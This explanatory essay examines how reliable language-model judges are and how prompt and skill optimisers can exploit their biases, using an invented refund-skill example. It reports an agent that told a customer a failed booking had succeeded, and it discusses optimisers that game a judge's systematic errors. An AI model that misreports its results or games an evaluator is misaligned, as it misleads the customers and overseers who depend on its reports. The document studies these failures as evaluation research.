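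Chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, allows for matches that would happen anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The expert used each of the four grades once, so a judge that ignored the articles would match the expert's grades 25% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.13.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two judges agreed on 87% of cases, but kappa was −0.05. Each judge gave a failing verdict in at least 90% of the cases it saw, so the two would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance. The high agreement is therefore no evidence that they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

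### Order and length

When a judge compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one it reads first. Zheng and colleagues described this in 2023, along with a preference for long answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the prompt is identical. If swapping the answers changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, the effect of order is 6 verdicts in 100.

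By this measure, answer order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6% for the newer ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, although some of those changes may have happened without the swap.

Cheap judges can also reintroduce order effects. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, but order affected all eight, changing up to 24% of verdicts, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore it. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the effect but doubles the cost.

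Length can bias a judge in either direction, because extra text can look thorough or long-winded. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges punished it. When the researchers padded the better answer, these judges too often switched to the worse one. Some of these switches may be reasonable, since padding makes an answer worse to read. Older tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge that punishes padding would have looked unbiased. A team that assumes judges prefer long answers, and adjusts scores to compensate, could now be correcting in the wrong direction.

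### Tone, confidence and leniency

Tone still affects new judges about as much as old ones. On questions with definite answers, the 2026 judges picked the better of two correct answers 94% to 98% of the time. The rate fell to between 77% and 84% after researchers padded one answer or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The better answer was meant to be the clearer one, and an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, so tone alone may not explain the whole drop.

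A confident tone is more dangerous when the agent has failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose booking failed with the message "payment amount does not add up". The agent told the customer the booking had succeeded, and a judge with a general rubric passed the run with high confidence. The error message was in the log the judge received, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's final message.

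The main error of judges that assess agents is leniency, which means passing work that should fail. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate computers. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as complete.

A lenient judge can greatly inflate a pass rate. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which covers feedback on school students' faulty programs, judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Suppose a judge that recognises 96% of good replies and 25% of bad ones marks 100 replies to refund requests, of which 70 are good. It passes about 67 of the good replies and 22 or 23 of the bad ones, so the pass rate is about 90% instead of 70%.

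A more detailed prompt can make a judge stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers available. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong passes. A long prompt with principles and examples reduced that share to 52.4% but hardly changed accuracy. The choice of model affected the type of error even more. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong fail, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong pass.

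The examples in a judge's prompt can also make it lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of examples labelled acceptable in the prompt of a judge that assessed answers to questions about videos. The judge's pass rate was 20 to 30 points above that of human raters when most examples were acceptable, and within 1.5 points of it when most were unacceptable. If the manager shows the judge four good refund replies and one bad one, the judge may pass too many replies. Replacing some of the good examples with bad ones is an easy precaution.

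### Preference for the judge's own family

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that language models tend to favor their own answers when judging, and linked this to their ability to recognise them. Yes-or-no criteria might be expected to prevent it, since they leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that its own output had failed with how often it did so for unrelated models:

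self-preference ratio = wrong-pass rate for its own outputs ÷ wrong-pass rate for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no preference. On IFEval's constraints, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so its wrong passes were rare, but they were heavily concentrated on its own work.

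On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by about 4 points out of 100 compared with a panel of judges, and Gemma-4B by nearly 11. This preference is common, but Llama models did not show it on this test.

Judges may prefer their own model's text because they find it predictable. Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was more closely linked to a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs, and to the length of those outputs, than to predictability. A judge doesn't need to see a name to recognise its own outputs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, found that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the preference, and that removing the rubric did not weaken it. If the refund agent runs on a Claude model, using a judge from another company is safer than hiding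 the agent's name.

### The order and wording of the rubric

A judge that marks one answer at a time may favour a grade because of its place in the list of grades. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated grading as a multiple-choice question and rotated the descriptions of five grades so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. When marking summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, whereas GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

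The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion up or down the list changed that criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points on a 5-point scale. Such shifts can change which answer wins. In a test with four candidate answers per prompt, the top answer under the usual order of grades differed from the top answer when scores were averaged over ten orders on 15% to 41% of prompts.

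Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the effect by about a third.

Judges can also read unintended meaning into the numbers on a scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges to rate how toxic sentences were, using a scale from −3 to 3 raised the ratings by an average of 0.31 points on the equivalent 1-to-7 scale. They suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Most of the judges' average ratings were still close to people's, so these design choices matter more for comparing two similar versions of a skill than for finding obviously bad work.

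### Random and consistent error

Suppose each score is the true quality plus a consistent error *b*, which is the same every time, and a random error with variance σ². If a team averages *n* scores with independent random errors, the expected squared error is:

b² + σ² ÷ n

If a judge has a consistent error of half a point and a random error with a standard deviation of one point, its mean squared error is 1.25 for a single score and 0.35 for an average of ten. Averaging more scores cannot reduce it below 0.25, the square of the consistent error.

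In the table of four articles, averaging leaves the mean absolute error at 0.8, because nearly every score is pulled towards 3. But the occasional 2 or 4 contains information about how the articles rank, which the average preserves.

Averaging a judge's scores reduces only the errors that vary between them. If a judge receives the same prompt ten times, any effect of the prompt's wording or layout is in all ten scores, and averaging cannot remove it. Xu and colleagues found that judges' scores came closer to human ratings when averaged over prompts that listed the grades in ten different orders. Repeating one order ten times achieved 8% of this improvement, while three different orders achieved 70%.

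A judge's scores can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* tested 58 similar prompts on 2,780 health and life science articles, which one researcher had scored for quality. Llama 4 Scout's rank correlation with the researcher's scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.40 depending on the prompt, and rose to 0.45 when each article's scores were averaged across all 58 prompts. For each of the five models tested this way, the averaged scores correlated more strongly with the researcher's than the scores from any single prompt did.

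Much of that gain may come from using 58 scores instead of one. A fairer comparison, using Gemma 3 27B, took ten scores per article whether it repeated one wording or mixed similar ones. Mixing raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.05 in 15 of 16 groups of prompts. The gain is modest, but the manager can get it without knowing which wording is best.

Varying the prompt did not remove every error. In about 1.7 million requests, Gemma never gave the lowest grade, although about 1% of the articles deserved it. Even prompts that asked for the lowest score an article might get did not produce that grade. The error occurred with every wording, so averaging over them could not correct it.

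Using several different models as judges does not fully solve the problem either, because they often make the same mistakes. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models mark each other's answers in *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* and found an average correlation of 0.61 between pairs of judges. They point out that such agreement shows reliability rather than validity, since judges may share training data and preferences.

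A team can correct a consistent error if it knows its size. In the earlier example, the judge passes 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones, and reports a pass rate of 89.7%. The true rate is:

(0.897 − 0.75) ÷ (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.70

The manager can estimate the two rates by having people mark a sample. But with a judge this lenient, dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the reported rate almost fivefold. *Beyond Consensus* uses a more elaborate statistical correction based on a small set of human labels, and reduces the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%. Such methods correct the total but don't show which replies the judge wrongly passed.

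### Rewriting the rubric to correct the judge

A team can try to correct individual verdicts by changing the judge's instructions. The optimiser then rewrites the rubric, instead of the skill, to make the verdicts match known outcomes.

Quinn and colleagues did this for agents with a method called RubricForge. They used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, in which a program checks the final state of the database to see whether the agent succeeded. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both the agent and the judge. The judge marked a few logs, and an optimiser then rewrote the rubric using the misjudged logs and their true outcomes. The researchers kept the version that did best on 26 validation runs, where correct verdicts rose from 17 to 20.

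The new rubric was then tested on 62 runs of other tasks, of which 52 had failed. The original rubric wrongly passed 9 of the failures and the new one 6. This is a third fewer, though the paper calls it "roughly half". The two rubrics disagreed on only three runs, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.248).

The judge was still poor with the new rubric. It passed only 2 of the 10 successful runs, the same number as with the old rubric, and it also passed six runs that had failed. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but a judge that failed every run would have been 84% accurate. On a second test, in which agents shopped online, the judge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the new rubric and 23 with the old one. The new rubric's scores ranked the runs slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.37, but their mean absolute error was worse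 (0.34 instead of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The new rubric does include a useful criterion, which requires explicit confirmation that the agent completed the customer's request. Without it, wrong passes rose from 6 to 7. The difference is one run, but the criterion directly targets the most common error in *OSReward*.

*Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues) reports a larger improvement, using answers by school students and teachers. Its method, CARO, starts with a confusion matrix, which counts how often answers deserving one grade received another. In one example, 25 answers that deserved 0 received 1. A model reads some of these answers, identifies why the judge misgraded them, and writes a rule to correct only that type of error. Here, the judge had given credit for vague phrases such as "some understanding", so the new rule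 requires specific evidence from the student's work.

The researchers argue that optimisers which handle all errors at once tend to write vague rules, because the errors call for conflicting changes. They compared CARO with one such optimiser, GradeOpt, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. On answers not used in the optimisation, kappa averaged 0.22 with the experts' original rubrics, 0.47 with GradeOpt and 0.56 with CARO, over three runs and 24 grading tasks. Accuracy was 51%, 70% and 78% respectively.

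Accuracy alone would have been misleading for some tasks. On one of them, CARO raised accuracy from 15% to 90%, but kappa was −0.02. The judge had probably learned to give nearly everyone the more common grade.

The two studies test different kinds of generalisation. Quinn and colleagues kept whole tasks out of the optimisation, so their rubric had to work on new customer requests. Chu and colleagues kept back a fifth of the answers, about 40 to 90 per task, and the judge marked them with a rubric optimised on other answers to the same question. Their result is encouraging for a team that marks the same kind of work repeatedly, such as refund emails, but it doesn't show that the rubric would help with a new question.

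### When people disagree

All these measures treat human marks as correct, but people often disagree. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 people rate how positive or negative each sentence was and 15 rate how toxic it was. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that also corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The judges also made larger errors on toxicity, with a mean absolute error above half a point in 83% of judge designs, compared with 3% for sentiment.

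The judges' alpha on toxicity was above 0.9 when compared with the average human rating, against 0.68 among the people themselves. An average of 15 ratings has much less random error than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with, and the higher alpha does not show that the judges understood toxicity better than people. A fair comparison would test how well each person's ratings match the average of the others.

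A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still make many mistakes. Suppose nine in ten people prefer the same reply in every pair of refund replies. Two people chosen at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person 90% of the time. A judge that reaches only 82% therefore sides with the minority on one pair in ten, as a typical person does. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which is consistent with a judge like this.

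The manager should therefore have at least two colleagues mark the same replies before comparing the judge's marks with either colleague's. If the colleagues disagree about whether a reply cites the right clause, the refund policy may be unclear, and settling which clause applies will improve both the human marks and the rubric. If they disagree about whether a reply sounds friendly, there may be no right answer for the judge to match, and recording how many people approve of the reply would be more informative than forcing them to agree on a grade.

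## How an optimiser rewrites a prompt or skill to raise its score

Once the support manager has a rubric and a judge with tolerable errors, an optimiser can start changing the refund skill. Most optimisers repeat the same steps:

1. Run the current text on some practice tasks and keep the outputs and logs. An optimiser that works on a document score skips the run and has a judge read the text instead.
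2. Collect a score and written feedback. The feedback may be an error message from a program, or a judge's explanation of which criteria failed and why.
3. Give a language model the current text and the feedback, and have it propose an edit.
4. Score the old and new texts, either on the same tasks or on separate selection tasks, which the optimiser uses only to choose between versions. If a judge gives this score, pleasing the judge becomes the objective.
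5. Apply the acceptance rule and keep one of the two texts.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or the edits no longer help. Then test the final text on held-out tasks, where a judge can serve as a check.

In pseudocode:

```
current = starting text
repeat until the budget runs out:
    outputs   = run(current, practice_tasks)
    feedback  = comment_on(outputs)            # judge as source of feedback
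    candidate = rewrite(current, feedback)
    old = score(current, selection_tasks)      # judge as objective
    new = score(candidate, selection_tasks)
    if accept(old, new):
        current = candidate
final_check(current, held_out_tasks)           # judge as check afterwards
```

A judge's mistakes do the most harm when its score is what the optimiser tries to raise. If the judge only gives feedback, a mistake may lead to a bad edit, but a test of task success can still screen it out. If the judge also chooses which version to keep, the same mistake can get the bad edit accepted. A judge that only checks the final text cannot influence the edits, unless the team keeps restarting the optimiser until the text does well on that check.

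In one round on the refund skill, with invented numbers, the agent answers ten test emails and the judge passes six replies. According to the judge's comments, the agent offered a refund without looking up the order in three of the four failures. The optimiser therefore replaces "Check the order date before you answer" with "Look up the order before you write anything. If you cannot find it, pass the email to a person." When the agent answers the same ten emails again, three of the old failures pass, but one reply that passed before now fails because it runs over 120 words. The score has risen from six to eight, so under the simplest acceptance rule the new version replaces the old one.

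### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser, short for Genetic-Pareto, that many later papers use as their point of comparison. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the original. In each round it picks one prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks. In a step called reflection, a second model then reads the scores, any written feedback and the traces, which are records of the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A score of 0 shows only that a run failed, but the trace may reveal where it went wrong.

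The second model then writes a revised prompt, known as a mutation. GEPA tests it on the same small batch and discards it unless the average score rises. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger set of selection tasks. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on that larger set.

The revised prompts can be much more detailed than the originals. One system answered questions by searching for documents twice, and its original prompt for the second search only asked for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds the instruction that the second search should find what the first one missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

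GEPA doesn't always build on the prompt with the best average. It finds the best score that any prompt has achieved on each selection task, and keeps as possible parents the prompts that hold at least one of these records. It also drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every task. Suppose four versions of the refund skill get these invented marks out of 10:

| Version | Ordinary refund | Two items | Disputed charge | Order system down | Average |
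|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.50 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6.00 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.75 |
| S | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5.00 |

A greedy optimiser would edit Q every time, so it would never build on R, the only version that handles emails when the order system is down. GEPA drops S and chooses among the others in proportion to the number of emails on which each is best, so it picks P half the time and Q and R a quarter of the time each.

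Across four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way of choosing parents gave an average score of 61.3. Always editing the best prompt gave 54.9, and keeping the top four gave 54.0. The original prompts scored 48.8.

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an optimiser that also selects worked examples for the prompt, reached 58.7. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO, which trains the model itself, reached 48.9. GRPO did better on competition maths, but it used 24,000 runs per benchmark, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. GEPA used most of its runs for scoring candidates for selection rather than diagnosing their failures.

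### Comparisons with simpler search

Results like these don't show how much of the gain comes from reflection and how much from trying many prompts and keeping the best. To find out, Chen (2026) tested a simpler loop in *Simplicity Goes Far*. A model writes a prompt from a few random examples of the task, a program scores the prompt on a fixed set of tasks, and the loop keeps the best prompt so far. The model never sees failures or edits an earlier prompt.

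With GPT-4.1 mini, the simple method matched GEPA's average of about 61% on the same six benchmarks, with 55% fewer runs and for $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and also led on one of the maths tests. The simple method did better at following precise instructions and protecting private information. Its results come from a single run, and on one benchmark Chen gave it a much longer search after a short one did poorly, so the tie is only approximate.

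Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, gave a coding agent a fixed collection of logs and asked it to write a skill file, instead of running the loop. The agent wrote programs to count events across all the logs and found, for instance, that 123 of 284 calls to one tool were exact duplicates. An optimiser that reads a few logs at a time could easily miss these duplicates.

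When every method had the same pool of tasks, the coding agent's skills raised success by an average of 16.6 points across four benchmarks, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. One pass cost about $1.60. However, GEPA was limited to 120 scored runs and still won on spreadsheet tasks. When Singh and colleagues gave the rival methods extra selection tasks and let them keep running the agent, the coding agent led on only two of the four benchmarks.

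Other comparisons don't produce a clear winner either. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested random search guided by errors, a genetic algorithm, and a team of agents that diagnosed failures by running code. None was best on all three benchmarks. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants of GEPA that score 20 candidates in full instead of 30. At least one variant came first on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, but several variants have more chances to come first than a single method does.

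Room for improvement may matter more than the choice of optimiser. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two recent open models, starting from one-line prompts. On maths problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model and returned Qwen's original prompt unchanged. A better prompt probably had less to fix there because the researchers supplied the documents, whereas the system that Agrawal and colleagues optimised had to search for them.

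Some of the gain in maths came from how the model presented its answers. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek included an instruction to give exact values instead of decimals, so some answers that had nearly matched the answer key now matched it. This is useful if a program reads the answers, but it doesn't mean the model has become better at maths.

### SkillAdam and a separate rating of the skills

An optimiser that works from a few tasks at a time can reverse its own earlier edits. It might add a rule to explain refusals fully, then delete it two rounds later because a reply was too long. *SkillAdam* (2026) tries to prevent this with two techniques modelled on Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks.

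The first is a list of known problems. Each entry describes an error and records whether it is still open and what happened when the optimiser tried to fix it. The optimiser takes this list into account when making the next edit, and an entry reopens if the error returns.

The second device limits the size of the next edit, depending on how unevenly the last one affected different tasks. Suppose an edit raises the marks of all ten refund replies by 0.5. The average gain is 0.5 and the variance is 0. Another edit raises five replies by 3 marks and lowers five by 2. The average gain is again 0.5, but the variance is about 6.9, so *SkillAdam* would allow only a small edit next. In full, where *V* is a running average of this variance and *V*ₘₐₓ is a cut-off:

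next edit limit = full limit × (1 − V ÷ Vₘₐₓ)

The program rounds this down and never lets it fall below a set minimum. It then runs both the old and new skills on the tasks that prompted the edit, because *SkillAdam* does not use a separate selection set. It accepts the edit only if at least one chosen measure improves by a set amount and no protected measure falls too far.

The paper mainly compares SkillAdam with SkillOpt, which accepts an edit only if the score rises on separate selection tasks. On five benchmarks with short tasks, SkillAdam's skills tied with SkillOpt's on one and led by at most 1.1 points on the others. The gap was larger on long planning tasks, where the average success rate was 28.3% for SkillAdam and 21.7% for SkillOpt. Much of that gap comes from travel planning, where SkillAdam's skills succeeded on 7 of 60 cases and SkillOpt's on 1. SkillAdam also used about a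 third as many tokens as SkillOpt during optimisation on the planning tasks.

A GPT-5.5 judge with frozen settings then rated the finished skills. It had played no part in accepting edits and wasn't told which method had produced each skill. It scored each skill from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how well the skill handles constraints and how easy it is to use. The judge rated every skill three times, and the researchers took the median score for each quality before averaging. The mean was 3.30 for SkillOpt and 3.88 for SkillAdam, whose skills scored higher in all ten comparisons.

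These are document scores. Ten wins out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, even though four of the comparisons come from one benchmark. But the averages don't show what the judge preferred. A gap of 0.58 could come from slightly better marks on all six qualities or from about 3.5 more marks on one of them. If SkillAdam's skills also tend to be longer or more neatly organised, a comparison of two methods can't separate the effect of that from the effect of better advice. Rating each skill three times doesn't remove a consistent preference for length or neat organisation.

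The two averages are also weak evidence about whether higher-rated skills work better. SkillAdam got higher ratings and did at least as well on the tasks, but this is only one comparison between two methods. On questions about US Treasury documents, the judge rated SkillAdam's skill higher even though both skills succeeded on 72.1% of the tasks. A stronger test would rate many versions of the same skill and check whether the higher-rated ones succeed more often.

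### Several judges, and blind comparison

A prompt optimised against one judge may become tailored to that judge. *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (ACL 2026) uses several judges to try to avoid this. To illustrate the general idea, suppose two judges each give the refund skill's current replies 7 out of 10. After an edit makes the agent cite three clauses instead of one, the first judge gives 9 and the second gives 5. An optimiser that relies on the first judge accepts the edit, but one that averages the two scores rejects it because the average is still 7.

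Several judges can give conflicting feedback, and an optimiser that tries to address it all at once may write a vague rule such as "be thorough but concise". Chu and colleagues described the same problem for rubrics. The optimiser could address the comments one at a time, but then each edit may undo the last. If all the judges overrate extra clauses, averaging their scores does not remove that bias.

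With Anthropic's skill-creator, the author supplies test prompts, with any files they need, and describes what a good result looks like. The tool runs the tests in parallel, using separate agents so that material from one test cannot affect another. A benchmark mode records the pass rate, time and number of tokens. Such tests showed that Anthropic's PDF skill had trouble placing text on forms without fillable fields, and the company fixed the problem by using the coordinates of text already on the page.

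To compare two versions of a skill, or a skill with no skill, skill-creator gives the outputs to a comparator agent that doesn't know which came from which. The agent therefore can't favour a reply because it comes from the "improved" version, though it may still prefer one for its length or position. With only ten comparisons, seven wins for the new refund skill would be weak evidence that it is better, because if the two versions were equally good, the new one would still win at least seven 17% of the time.

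The tool also checks a skill's description against sample prompts and suggests changes if the skill fails to trigger when needed or triggers wrongly. Anthropic reports that this improved triggering for five of its six public document skills.

### How noise lets a useless edit through

In the round described earlier, the refund skill went from six passes to eight, but the new wording may have made no difference. Agents' answers and judges' verdicts both vary from run to run. Suppose the old and new versions each have a 70% chance of passing on any email. If both answer ten emails, the new version will score higher 40% of the time and lead by two or more 23% of the time. If an optimiser accepts any edit that scores higher and tries five that make no difference, with fresh runs each time, it has about a 92% chance of accepting at least one.

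The manager could demand a larger lead or use more emails. The table shows the chance of accepting an edit if it leaves the true pass rate at 70%, lowers it to 60%, or raises it to 80%.

| Acceptance rule | Useless edit | Harmful edit | Helpful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 emails, any lead | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| 10 emails, lead of at least 3 | 11% | 5% | 22% |
| 100 emails, any lead | 47% | 6% | 94% |
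| 100 emails, lead of at least 8 | 12% | under 1% | 66% |

Testing on more emails makes harmful edits much less likely to get through. It doesn't keep out useless edits on its own, because one version nearly always scores at least slightly higher, but it lets the manager require a clear lead without rejecting most of the helpful edits. These figures assume all emails are equally hard. If some nearly always pass or fail, the scores will vary less.

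A useless edit still has costs. It can make the skill longer and harder to maintain, and it raises the reported score without improving anything. The problem grows when an optimiser picks the best of several candidates. If it writes four useless versions and tests each on ten emails, the best will pass about 8.4 on average instead of 7. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain that the best of *k* useless candidates will appear to have:

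apparent gain ≈ (σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here *n* is the number of selection tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old scores. In one run, SkillOpt tested 20 edits on 100 HotpotQA questions, with σ = 0.323. The formula gives about 7.9 points, but it tends to overestimate, and a simulation put the typical figure at 5.9 points. SkillOpt accepted one edit because it raised the score by 0.8 points, which is well within the range of chance. The edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers, and the score on 500 held-out questions fell by 6.2 points.

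A gain larger than the noise is more likely to carry over to new tasks, but it may not. In the maths test with DeepSeek, GEPA's best prompt gained 6.0 points on the selection tasks, where the noise was estimated at 3.4, and most of the gain carried over to new problems. With Qwen on HotpotQA, however, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection questions but lost 3.2 on the held-out ones.

Most edits may be harmful once the obvious problems are gone. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites did, depending on the model and task. A further study kept any version that scored higher on a reused set of selection tasks. With 16 tasks in the set, the final score was 13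 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### Stricter acceptance rules

*HERO* (2026) compares the old and new prompts on the same tasks and counts each task as fixed, broken or unchanged. It runs more tests on candidate prompts whose benefit is uncertain, and accepts the best one only if its average gain exceeds a set margin. In the refund round, three fixes and one break give an average gain of 0.2 per email, so HERO would have rejected the edit if the margin were 0.25.

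*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of such a margin. The starting prompt already worked well on six kinds of maths problem, so few real improvements remained. With no margin, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on a separate test, and in 7 of 10 runs accuracy at some point fell more than 2 points below an earlier level. A margin of one standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured gain, prevented all such falls and left the total gain about the same, at 3.4 points instead of 3.7. A margin of two standard errors reduced the gain to 1.3 points.

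Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules, but over a whole run none reliably beat keeping any version with a higher score. This is compatible with Hamm and Zhang's test, where the margin prevented temporary losses but didn't increase the final gain. Stricter rules may add little because the current version's score on the selection tasks can already be inflated by luck. If the optimiser keeps using the same tasks, later candidates have to beat that inflated score. This keeps out many useless edits even without a margin, but also some helpful ones.

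An average can also hide a serious loss on one kind of task. In one of Hamm and Zhang's runs, the first accepted edit raised average accuracy from 39% to 61%, while accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. In 13 of 30 runs with no check on individual categories, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level. All had recovered by the end, so testing only the final prompt would have missed every case. These temporary losses matter if the shop deploys each accepted version immediately.

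A rule that rejects an edit if any type of email gets noticeably worse than under the current version still lets small losses add up. If the manager tolerates a drop of 5 points per edit, four edits could take disputed charges from 80% to 60% without breaking the rule. Comparing each candidate with the original skill prevents this, apart from measurement errors. In Hamm and Zhang's experiment, no run with this comparison had a loss of more than 20 points, but the average gain was 37 points, compared with 44 under the simplest rule.

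Whichever rule the optimiser uses, the manager needs separate tasks to measure how much the skill has improved. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 tasks never used for selection removes the average overstatement. A single estimate of this kind is still typically off by about 6 points, so an apparent gain of 4 points on 64 emails could easily be no gain.

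## How prompt optimisation exploits a judge's mistakes

Testing on more emails reduces the risk of accepting an edit to the refund skill that scored well by chance, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that the judge makes every time. Suppose the judge overrates replies that cite three clauses of the refund policy. An edit that makes the agent cite three clauses will then raise the score as reliably on a hundred emails as on ten, and it will still pass a stricter acceptance rule.

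### The true reward and the proxy reward

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper that Wahi published in September 2026, describes this problem with two quantities. The true reward *R* is the mark an output deserves, and the proxy reward *R̂* is the mark the judge gives it. Each has an average over all the tasks and all the outputs that a prompt produces:

J = average of R

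Ĵ = average of R̂

gap = Ĵ − J

Overoptimisation occurs when a change raises the judge's score, Ĵ, but lowers the true reward, J. Nobody can observe J directly, so a team has to estimate it with something other than the judge, such as an expert's marks or separately written tests.

In an invented example, the judge passes 95% of good refund replies, 90% of bad replies that cite three clauses, and 40% of other bad replies. With the current skill, 70% of replies are good. Rewrite A tells the agent to look up the order first, which raises the share of good replies to 80%. Rewrite B tells the agent to cite three clauses in every reply, which leaves less room for the answer and lowers the share to 60%. The proxy reward for B is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.93.

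| Version | True reward | Proxy reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current skill | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.085 |
| Rewrite A | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.040 |
| Rewrite B | 0.600 | 0.930 | 0.330 |

An optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will choose B, and the shop's replies will get worse. If the optimiser had never generated B, it would have chosen A, and the replies would have improved with the same judge.

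The judge's ordinary leniency does no harm here, since A still beats the current skill. Errors are dangerous when they favour some outputs over others, because an optimiser can raise the score by making the favoured outputs more common.

Gaming doesn't always lower the true reward, since an edit can also raise the proxy and leave the work as it was.

### Training, selection and prompt editing

A team can try to raise a judge's score by training the model, selecting the highest-scoring of several outputs, or editing the prompt. All three methods can exploit the same mistake in judging. If the judge overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can pick the wordiest answer, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate.

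Selection is the easiest to analyse. In best-of-*n*, the model produces *n* outputs and the program returns the one that the judge scores highest. A common measure of how far this changes the system's behaviour is the KL divergence. For each output, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages these over the outputs of the new system. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n*, with natural logarithms:

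KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

For *n* = 16 the limit is about 1.84. The formula includes log *n* because picking the best of 16 can make an output at most 16 times as likely. It subtracts nearly 1 because most outputs gain less than that.

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. In the paper's example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-16 returns the better answer almost every time, but that is still less than double its original probability, so the divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69.

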